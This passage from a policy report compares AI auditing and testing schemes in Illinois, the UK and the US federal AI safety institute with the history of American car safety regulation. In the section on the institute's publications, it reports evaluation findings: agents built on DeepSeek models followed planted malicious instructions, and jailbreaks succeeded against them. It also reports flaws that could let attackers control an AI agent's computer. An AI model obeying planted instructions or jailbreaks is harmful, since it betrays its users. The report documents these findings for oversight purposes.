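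Illinois has gone further. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and belong to a group with annual revenue above $500 million. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make payment depend on the results, for example by offering a bonus for a favourable report. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. However, the developer can still choose another auditor the following year, so d may stay high.

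The auditor's task is also limited. Each developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this and related duties. An auditor could report that a company had released a model in breach of its own rules, but a company that followed weak rules could still receive an entirely favourable audit. Auditing is therefore a form of measurement, and the law does not give auditors the power to block a release.

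The developer has to publish a summary and a copy of the audit report, but it can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company covered by the audit rule, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so a developer expecting a very damaging report might find the fine cheaper than complying, although openly breaking the law would also damage its reputation.

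In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, to stop developers from choosing their own. Companies that opted in would fund it through fees. Auditors could write critical reports without worrying that the developer would hire someone else next time, so d would fall close to zero and even a small chance of discovery would favour honesty.

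Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their plan with crash tests, aircraft certification and the auditing of public companies. They write that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on testers those companies select. That is slightly too strong, since the US institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, though it needed Anthropic's agreement to do so.

The plan's weakness is that joining is voluntary. In the first model, a developer with less than an 85% chance of passing a published test doesn't join, and a stricter clearinghouse would probably deter more developers. If the clearinghouse depends on developers' fees, the commercial pressure would move from individual auditors to the clearinghouse, which might hesitate to assign its toughest auditors. Combining the clearinghouse's assignment method with Illinois's compulsory audits would solve much of this problem.

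| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK assurance market | The customer, often the developer | The customer | No |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, subject to rules on independence | Yes, if large enough |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | No |

DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Developers would still hire their own auditors. The threat of losing a licence would raise R, but d would stay about the same as in Illinois.

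### Building testers before limits

Advocates of growing the assurance industry argue that limits on AI, like limits on insecure software, require reliable tests and people who can check compliance. For example, if lawmakers ban the release of models that can help build biological weapons, a regulator needs a reliable test for that ability and people who can run it. A government that waits for the ban before training testers may have to delay enforcement or depend on the developers' own results.

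Reasonable evidence suggests a shortage of testers. British assurance firms told DSIT that they struggled to find staff with the right mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained their own auditors, because practical courses were scarce and expensive. Illinois requires its auditors to have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so it will need firms with that experience by 2028. Firms that learn the work by serving willing customers could later take on compulsory audits.

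A subsidised market may not produce tests good enough to enforce a limit. DSIT wrote in the roadmap that the quality of services on sale was unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum study suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. NPL's new centre could help with this, but more revenue for the industry would not if buyers cannot tell good tests from bad ones.

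Access is an even harder problem for a voluntary market. DSIT found that outside testers often could not get the information they needed, because developers feared exposing trade secrets or had other priorities. DSIT thinks developers' better access may help explain why they are the largest group of suppliers. It responded by having the consortium map what testers need, as a first step towards guidelines. Illinois instead imposes a legal duty, which provides access that industry support has not. Developers must give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though they can impose security rules.

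Laws also seem to create demand for testing. DSIT cited research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, as suggesting that more British customers were looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when they bought assurance. A legal limit may need an existing testing market to work, but it can also create one with private money. In Illinois, for example, developers will pay for the audits instead of the state.

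The advocates have the least evidence for the political step in their argument, that a government will impose limits once an industry can test compliance with them. In November 2024 DSIT wrote that the government intended to introduce binding requirements for the few companies building the most powerful AI systems. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, an MP was still asking whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, had just listed three ways the government was making sure that AI developed responsibly: the assurance sector, the UK institute and regulation "at the point of use". A month later, when asked about independent testing of the AI that public bodies buy, the government said it was "considering" more assurance of specific products (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

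A larger assurance industry could eventually change the politics, because firms that sell audits would profit from a law requiring them. These firms would have less reason to support a ban, since a developer that cannot release a system does not need to pay for yearly testing.

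## Car safety research tied to the health of the car industry

British ministers hope to build an AI testing industry first and add binding limits later. American car safety developed in the opposite order. In 1966 Congress banned the sale of cars that failed federal standards, and federal research then helped show how strict those standards could be. Protecting the commercial health of car makers later became an official aim, which affected research and legal limits differently.

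### A safety law without an economic argument

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the Secretary of Commerce to issue safety standards for new vehicles, the first by 31 January 1967, and banned the sale of vehicles that did not meet them. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000, capped at $400,000 for a related series. Such standards required protective equipment, including seat belts, but the sales ban was a restraint on the industry.

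The Act's stated purpose was to reduce accidents, deaths and injuries, with no mention of jobs or competitiveness. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the Senate approved its bill 76–0 and the House 371–0, and the final law was much stricter than the administration's first proposal. Congress could therefore limit a major industry on safety grounds alone, at least in a year when that industry was prospering.

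Congress took costs into account by requiring a standard to be "practicable" as well as meet the need for safety. The Secretary also had to consider research results when setting a standard, so research showing that companies could build a safer car at a reasonable price could justify a stricter one. If federal money paid for more than a minimal part of a project, the results had to be "freely and fully available to the general public", so a company could not gain exclusive rights to them by contributing.

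### The Research Safety Vehicles

In the second half of the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, paid two contractors to build prototypes called Research Safety Vehicles. Minicars, a small Californian company that built one of them, said the aim was to supply data for the safety requirements of the mid-1980s. The work also had to show that those requirements were compatible with fuel economy, clean air and affordable prices. The programme's economic aims therefore mainly concerned costs to drivers. Its data could also help NHTSA set tighter limits on what companies sold.

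The other contractor, Calspan, worked with Chrysler to improve a 1976 production car using methods already familiar to manufacturers. Minicars started with a new design and built the body from hollow sections of thin steel filled with plastic foam. In a crash, these sections folded up like an accordion and absorbed energy at a nearly constant force. Most of the results below come from *Research Safety Vehicle Tests Show Promise*, by Kossar, NHTSA's technical manager for the contracts.

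| Test of the Minicars car | Result |
|---|---|
| Into a rigid barrier at 50 mph | The car protected both front occupants |
| Side crash with a large car at a closing speed of 50 mph | The car protected the front occupant on the struck side |
| Radar braking from 38.9 mph towards a fixed target | The car stopped before contact without help from the driver |
| Radar braking from 46.1 and 50.5 mph | The brakes removed at least half the car's energy before impact |
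| Head-on crash with a 1979 Dodge Challenger | The dummies in the Minicars car stayed within injury limits, and those in the Challenger did not |

Federal standards at the time required cars to protect occupants in a 30 mph barrier crash. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so at 50 mph the Minicars car had to absorb (50/30)², or about 2.8, times as much energy. It protected its occupants without requiring them to fasten seat belts.

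Kossar was describing his own agency's programme, but a separate test report on the head-on crash gives his account some support. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Minicars research safety vehicle to 1979 Dodge Challenger crash test report* gives the closing speed as 86.52 mph, and NHTSA recorded the injury measurements for both cars. The research safety vehicles were still prototypes. Kossar wrote that the radar and other electronics needed further development, and the brakes were standard Fiat parts because Minicars had saved its money for newer technology.

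The programme ended in 1981. The remaining cars sat in the Transportation Department's basement until 1990, according to Jalopnik's *How The U.S. Government Killed The Safest Car Ever Built*. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, says in *Destruction of the Research Safety Vehicle (RSV)* that an NHTSA official ordered their destruction that October. Some of the final crashes produced data, and the group says the Calspan car achieved some of the best side-impact results on record. But on 1 July 1991 NHTSA crashed the Minicars show car into a barrier at 50 mph with no dummies inside and the airbags switched off.

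Jerry Curry, who then led NHTSA, said the cars were obsolete and that anyone who could learn from them had already done so. Joan Claybrook, who had overseen the programme until 1980, compared the destruction of the cars to the Nazis burning books. That comparison overstates the loss, since the test reports survived. The greater problem was that no company had to build the safer car the research had shown was possible. Whether companies built one depended on the standards, which by 1981 were under review for economic reasons.

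### Judging rules by what they cost

American car makers lost $4.3 billion in 1980, and domestic production fell to its lowest level in 19 years. In a statement on 6 April 1981 (Reagan Library, 1981), President Reagan blamed "strangling regulations" as well as the national economy. He promised to help the industry "restore its competitive position" by cutting rules from NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

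The accompanying fact sheet, in the White House's *Materials on President Reagan's Program of Regulatory Relief* (1981), announced plans to cancel, revise or propose afresh 34 regulations. The administration expected these actions, together with one change to emissions law, to save manufacturers $1.4 billion in capital and consumers $9.3 billion over five years, or about $150 per vehicle. Changes to NHTSA's rules accounted for $0.6 billion of the capital savings and $5.0 billion of the consumer savings.

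The savings table had no column for deaths or injuries. If a rule costs C and prevents harm worth H, then

net gain from cancelling it = C − H.

The table recorded only C, so every rule looks worth cancelling, and the most expensive rule looks most worth cancelling, however much harm it prevents. Cancelling a rule that cost $1 billion and prevented $3 billion of harm would appear to save $1 billion, but it would leave the country $2 billion worse off.

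The administration argued that it could relax some rules "with little or no cost to worthwhile regulatory goals" and postpone others until the industry had adapted. Two months earlier, Reagan had ordered agencies to assess both the benefits and the costs of major new rules, so the one-sided table came from a package designed to rescue an industry, not from the administration's general method.

As part of the package, NHTSA also agreed to waive its ban on joint submissions from car companies about future rules, and the Attorney General promised to consider lifting a 1969 court decree that restricted joint statements on safety and emissions standards. Companies could then present a common position to their regulator.

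Before Reagan, Jimmy Carter had also offered to ease planned car regulations for economic reasons, and he expected the changes to add about $500 million to the industry's cash flow. Reagan's package went further. It included dropping bumper standards and reviewing a rule that would have required airbags or other automatic protection by 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US seeks letup to aid Detroit*.

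### The airbag rule in the Supreme Court

The automatic-protection rule let manufacturers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened themselves around the occupant. Regulators had already issued about 60 official notices proposing, changing or delaying it. The version adopted in 1977 would have covered large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984. NHTSA estimated in 1980 that automatic protection would save about 9,000 more lives a year once every car had it.

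In February 1981 the new Transportation Secretary, Drew Lewis, reopened the rule because of the industry's difficulties. NHTSA cancelled it that October for a different stated reason, which was that the manufacturers' choice of design had reduced the rule's expected benefit. In 1977 the agency had expected manufacturers to fit airbags to 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to fit automatic belts to about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and it was unwilling to impose costs of about $1 billion for so small a gain.

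The insurance company State Farm and an insurers' association sued. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Ins. Co.* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. He reasoned that if detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to consider requiring airbags, which NHTSA still described as effective. Yet "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." All nine justices agreed on this point.

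The justices split 5–4 on the belts. An appeals court had found that the rule would justify its cost if belt use rose by 13 percentage points. In surveys, drivers whose cars had automatic belts used them at more than double the rate for ordinary belts. NHTSA replied that those cars would not start with the belt unfastened, and that their buyers were not typical. Justice White accepted that the agency could discount the surveys, but he held that it had to consider inertia, since an automatic belt keeps working once an occasional user reconnects it, until someone detaches it. Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues thought NHTSA had explained itself adequately, and he added that a newly elected administration could reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits.

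The ruling left NHTSA free to consider the industry's finances. White wrote that the agency was right to look at costs, but should remember that Congress intended safety to be "the pre-eminent factor under the Act". The Court sent the decision back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install airbags. The U.S. Department of Justice later described the result as a new rule phasing in automatic protection over four years from 1 September 1986.

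The economic argument therefore only delayed the limit. Judges could test NHTSA's reasons against the Act's safety purpose, and the insurers had a commercial reason to sue because they paid for injuries. The research programme had much weaker protection. The Act required NHTSA to do necessary research but let it choose which projects to run, so a court challenge to the end of the Research Safety Vehicles would probably have failed.

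### Estimating the lives saved

The 1981 table had left out lives saved. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015), NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated that safety technologies in cars and light trucks had saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half.

He started with people who had died in crashes and used NHTSA's earlier evaluations of each technology to work out how many more would have died without it. If D people died while protected by a technology that cuts the risk of death by a fraction e, then

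lives saved = D × e / (1 − e).

If seat belts cut the risk of death by 45% and 1,000 people died while wearing them, about 1,818 would have died without belts, so the belts saved about 818 lives. Kahane repeated the calculation for each technology in a fixed order so that he did not count the same life twice.

Federal standards were not responsible for all 613,501 lives saved. Kahane also counted equipment that manufacturers installed before a standard required it, and some improvements that were never compulsory. Even for compulsory equipment, he compared cars that had the technology with cars that did not, without estimating how many companies would have installed it anyway. Seat belts also saved lives partly because of state laws, which did much to persuade people to wear the belts that standards had put in every car.

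Airbags are better evidence that standards made a difference. They had performed well in tests during the 1970s, but in 1981 manufacturers still planned to use automatic belts in nearly every car. The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 required airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s.

### A partnership for competitiveness

In 1993 the government tried to help the same manufacturers through research instead of lighter rules. On 29 September President Clinton and the heads of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000) lists the partnership's three goals, in order: to improve American competitiveness in manufacturing, to put commercially viable innovations into ordinary cars, and to develop a family car by 2004 that could get up to about 80 miles per gallon.

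GAO estimated that federal research supporting the Partnership came to about $1.25 billion from fiscal year 1995 through 1999. About 84% went to energy efficiency and 16% to manufacturing. Safety had no category of its own, and GAO listed crashworthiness with programme administration among miscellaneous items that together took about 9% of the efficiency money. Crashworthiness therefore received less than $100 million, or under 8% of the total, and possibly far less.

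The Transportation Department, which includes NHTSA, contributed $43.5 million by GAO's figures, or about 3% of the total. The National Research Council's *Major Crosscutting Issues* (1999), part of an expert review of the Partnership, gives lower figures for 1998 and 1999, which would reduce the department's contribution to $30 million.

Safety was mostly a design requirement in the programme. The new car had to meet federal safety standards, just as it had to carry a certain amount of luggage. The programme spent little on safety, but engineers had to consider it because of these standards, which Congress had authorised in 1966.

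Meeting that condition was difficult, because the car had to weigh about 2,000 pounds, 1,200 less than a comparable car of the time. In a collision, two cars exert equal forces on each other, so the lighter one slows down more violently:

deceleration of light car / deceleration of heavy car = 3,200 / 2,000 = 1.6.

The National Research Council thought engineers could solve the problem with structures that absorbed more energy for their weight. But it had not examined the Partnership's safety work in depth, and it described vehicle safety research as "in its infancy". It recommended that NHTSA take part in crash studies of light vehicles. Minicars had worked on protecting people in light cars two decades earlier, and NHTSA had destroyed the show car two years before the Partnership began.

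This looks like the critics' composition effect, but the budget does not establish it, because the Partnership was never a safety programme and there is no earlier division of the same money to compare. The Partnership also had no appropriation of its own. GAO added up existing research programmes at five agencies and found that 45% of the money was either only indirectly connected to the Partnership's goals or not coordinated with its technical teams. The competitiveness argument may therefore have brought in much less than $1.25 billion in new money.

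The companies reported spending about $980 million on related research in 1999, almost four times the average annual federal contribution. They told GAO that they aimed their own work at products they could sell soon, while federal laboratories did more basic science. If so, public money paid for some work that companies would have neglected, but that work mostly concerned engines and materials.

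The Partnership also shows how ease of measurement can influence priorities within an economic programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* attributes the focus on fuel economy to progress on that goal being easy to measure, unlike progress on the other two. All three companies had shown concept cars by March 2000, but they told GAO they were unlikely to sell such cars soon because American buyers preferred larger vehicles. Trinkle's *A Vehicle for Change* (2009), a study for RAND, concluded that the technical achievements were limited but that relations between the government and the industry had improved. Better relations could help a regulator obtain information, or make it reluctant to impose costs.

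### From automated highways to crash avoidance

The 1991 transport act that required airbags also ordered the Transportation Department to develop a prototype of a fully automated highway, with a road or test track in operation by 1997. The goals for this area of research included American competitiveness and a new domestic industry, as well as safety and less congestion. A consortium that included General Motors, universities and engineering companies did much of the work.

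In August 1997 the consortium demonstrated cars that steered, braked and kept their distance automatically on a motorway near San Diego. The department withdrew its support soon afterwards. In 1998 Congress authorised the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which concentrated on helping human drivers avoid crashes, for example through collision warnings.

The automated highway programme promised a new industry and had a successful public demonstration, but the government still replaced it with a programme aimed more directly at safety, accepting the loss of a prestigious technology. This is evidence that economic aims do not always draw money away from safety.

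The switch from automated highways to collision warnings is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that economic aims favour safety work companies can sell. A collision warning can go into next year's models, while an automated highway needs special roads and many equipped cars before anyone benefits. The switch therefore brought the research closer to the market as well as to preventing crashes, and neither programme was mainly about limits.

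In 2024 NHTSA issued a standard requiring automatic emergency braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. The Minicars prototype had used radar to brake automatically more than forty years earlier. By 2024 manufacturers had voluntarily fitted simpler systems to most new cars, so the standard would contribute mainly by requiring better performance, including at higher speeds and in the dark.

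### Automated driving and the language of leadership

Federal policy on self-driving cars again combines safety with national leadership. In January 2020 the Transportation Department and the White House published *Ensuring American Leadership in Automated Vehicle Technologies*. Despite its title, the document lists safety first among its principles, ahead of efficient markets and coordination between agencies.

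The framework that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced in April 2025 also listed safety first among its three principles. The other two were to remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and to enable commercial deployment, and Duffy presented the policy as part of a race with China. The first measures taken under the framework are better evidence of its priorities than the order of its principles. NHTSA shortened its crash-reporting requirements for automated vehicles and extended an exemption scheme for imported vehicles to American-built ones. In September 2025 the department announced plans to revise standards written for cars with human drivers.

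Some of these changes may barely reduce safety. A driverless vehicle does not need a gear lever, so requiring one keeps it off the road without protecting anybody. Crash reporting is different because it is a form of measurement that NHTSA relies on to decide when to investigate or order a recall. Removing duplicate reports would save everyone time, but raising the reporting threshold could hide an early pattern of minor crashes.

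The regulator also needs staff to read the reports. NHTSA had 675 employees in the 2023 fiscal year for all its work on cars, trucks and drivers. The federal job cuts of early 2025 reduced its small office for automated driving. Soon after, the new framework, which lists safety as its first principle, gave that office more exemptions to assess.

The UK has used economic arguments to support a law with stronger limits. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself on British roads, and the authorities can suspend or withdraw that authorisation. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers promoted the law as a way to create 38,000 jobs and an industry worth up to £42 billion by 2035. They argued that companies would invest once they knew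 the rules. That argument gives a government an economic reason to adopt limits early.

The June 2025 industrial strategy included £150 million of public money for CAM Pathfinder, a programme to help companies develop and deploy self-driving technology. That month the government also brought forward pilots of self-driving taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026, although it did not expect to implement the full Act until the second half of 2027. The pilots still need permits, but officials have to judge the first applications before the rest of the system is in place.

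## The US AI safety institute and its changes of mission

The US AI Safety Institute has no legal backing like that of NHTSA, which tests cars under a law that bans the sale of those that fall short. The Commerce Department created the institute by announcement in November 2023 to carry out part of President Biden's executive order on AI, and later officials changed its name and tasks without a vote in Congress. Its appropriation has barely changed, so the size of its budget does not explain most of the changes in its work.

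### Six changes to the mandate

| Date | Text | Added | Removed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding announcement | Evaluation of advanced models, safety standards, ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Any power over companies |
| March 2025 | Research partners' agreement | Reducing "ideological bias", economic competitiveness | "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" |
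| June 2025 | Renaming statement | Comparisons with foreign models, opposition to foreign regulation | "Safety" in the name, authentication of content |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recruiting experts, tracking AI progress | Binding force and money |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of models' cyber abilities, led by other agencies | Any mention of the institute |
| Autumn 2026 | The name CAISSI | "Super Intelligence" | "AI" |

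The Commerce Department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) put the institute in charge of federal work on "AI safety and trust", especially evaluating the most advanced models. It also promised testing environments where researchers could study new risks and "address known impacts". But the institute could not force a company to submit a model or delay a release.

Officials were already framing the institute's work in economic terms before the Trump administration strengthened that framing. The institute's first strategy rested on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, published in May 2024. By August, NIST was describing the institute's task as developing tests and guidelines to "help accelerate safe AI innovation".

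In November 2024 the institute also set up a national security taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists "American leadership in AI development" as one of the taskforce's aims. The taskforce continued after the change of government and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

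NIST made the first deletions in March 2025, from the agreement that outside organisations sign to do research with the institute. In 2023 it had invited them to help "enable safe and trustworthy AI". WIRED reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Partners plan their work around this agreement, so changing it could affect research more directly than renaming the institute.

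In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* had described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), although the institute had never had the power to impose restrictions.

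Lutnick kept the voluntary testing of American models but told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Read strictly, "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as AI escaping human control. He also added tests of adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and told the institute to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last task is the only one in either the founding announcement or the renaming statement that deals directly with restraint, and it directs the institute to oppose it.

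In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended additional tasks for the institute. It also wanted the consortium of research partners to help develop measurement methods that would "promote the development of AI". FedScoop reports that NIST relaunched the consortium on that basis in May 2026 and dropped "safety" from its title. It describes this as part of a trend away from safety. NIST now lists investment and "economically beneficial adoption" among its goals.

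The consortium's working groups changed less than its goals. One of the six covers risks and impacts, another covers the bias and limitations of generative AI, and NIST has restarted a third on chemical and biological security. NIST admits qualified organisations in the order they apply. Despite the economic language in the consortium's goals, a safety researcher with the right skills does not have to promise any economic benefit to join.

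The institute's latest name is the least informative about its mission, because the change came from a rule that applies equally to NASA. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump said he disliked anything "artificial".

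### What the institute has published

The institute's main public work falls mostly into one of the four classes.

| Work | Date | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidelines on managing the misuse of advanced models | July 2024, revised January 2025 | Measuring and protective, with an element of restraint |
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | Measuring |
| Security flaws found in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | September 2025 | Measuring, followed by a protective fix |
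| Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | September 2025 | Measuring |
| Request for comments on deploying AI agents securely | By May 2026 | Protective |
| Research agreement with OpenMined | After June 2025 | Measuring |

The draft guidelines came closest to restraining developers. One objective was for developers to make sure they had managed the risk of misuse before deploying a model. A developer that followed this advice might have to hold a model back, but the advice was voluntary. The institute produced both drafts before Trump took office.

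The institute's 2025 change of mission shows in its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which compared the company's models with American ones. The institute found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

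Those are real safety findings, and anyone choosing a model for an AI agent would want to know them. They also help American companies by steering customers away from a foreign competitor. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) praises the research both for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" and for supporting American leadership. This kind of evaluation lets a government pursue safety and industrial policy at once, but the two goals conflict when a test embarrasses an American company.

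The institute kept looking for faults in American products. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had found two flaws that together could let an attacker take control of the computer its ChatGPT agent was using. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to welcome the finding, since the fix made its product safer without delaying it. A finding that the agent should not be on sale would have tested the institute's relationship with OpenAI more.

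The agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations, addresses the fear that secrets will be exposed, which also limits British testers' access. NIST's *Announcement* presents the research as a way to make evaluations secure. If the research succeeds, it would help a voluntary tester and a regulator equally.

In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, which the department renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Although the administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, the number of companies with testing agreements had risen from two to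 five.

### Executive Order 14409 and the end of public reports

In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. On 2 June Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that defends civilian government networks to design a new testing scheme. They must develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Participation is voluntary, and the order states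 that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licences or permits.

The institute does not appear in the order. The Commerce Department, represented by the director of NIST, is only one of several offices that the three lead bodies consult. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still describes the institute as having a role in the government's framework for testing models before release, so it may do some of the work without leading it.

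Trump provided no new money in the order, but he told the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes with funds available for developers of AI tools that find software flaws. This instruction could lead to more money for protective work, but it only requires the office to find out whether such funds exist. The stated reason is security more than jobs or exports, although the order's opening section also includes the phrase "global AI dominance".

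A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the institute to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The reports had still not resumed in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

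There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, but not for halting every report. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker, and a developer may need time to repair a weakness. The institute could have withheld the dangerous details and released the rest. It had published its tests of Claude and DeepSeek without causing any obvious harm.

Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June asking them to let the institute publish again where possible. He argued that its research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" because other researchers and companies can build on it. Budd was using an economic argument to defend openness that others had opposed on security grounds. This complicates critics' expectation that economic framing will weaken public oversight, though his letter had not succeeded by early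 November.

### Directors and the White House

Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised President Biden on technology and financial regulation, first led the institute. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, who held the post for four days. According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported that the White House had him removed after realising where he had worked. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model at the time.

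His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

The institute moved closer to the White House. In October *The Information* reported that three of its senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had addressed his letter to the same two men. According to Reuters' summary, Lutnick had invited them six months earlier to help manage the institute, and a White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November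 that the arrangement was informal.

Some critics fear that the White House could now alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that officials close to the president may win the institute more attention and money. Both are predictions, and the first is hard to check because the reports are no longer public, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened them.

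### Ten million dollars, or fifteen

Published figures for the institute's current budget range from $10 million to $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the Associated Press uses that figure, which it says is about an eighth of what the UK institute receives. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the budget at $15 million. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for technology, because the loan covered both fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP's total is the better measure of what the institute could spend in fiscal 2026, but $10 million is the better figure now because that year and the loan period both ended on 30 September.

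The institute obtained the loan before the word "safety" was removed from its name. Congress had also provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, when the institute was new. The appropriation was the same two years later, after the renaming and the AI Action Plan, though inflation had slightly reduced its value.

IFP estimates that the institute would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. The four groups of tasks account for $52 million, including $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring AI progress. The rest of the $84 million would pay for computing, contractors and support staff.

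Its assumptions also make it possible to translate budgets into people. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits. It adds 10% for overheads, then a further 10% of the running total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With N employees,

budget = 350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 × N ≈ 454,000 × N.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
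| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Bill approved in committee, June 2026 | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what the tasks require | 185 |
| $100 million | Amendment withdrawn in committee | 220 |

The staff numbers are rough because IFP's flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. IFP also favours a larger institute. Even so, a few dozen people cannot test every important model from five American companies, study the Chinese ones and write standards. $10 million would also leave less than $700,000 a year for computing.

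The president's budget request is the best evidence that framing affects the amount of funding. It would give the institute an $11 million base and another $16 million for rapid testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. In 2025 the same administration had proposed cuts across the government, including at NIST, but it was now asking for much more money for the institute, which is part of NIST. It prepared the request before the new models of spring 2026, so alarm about those models cannot explain it. The request provides no money unless Congress appropriates it.

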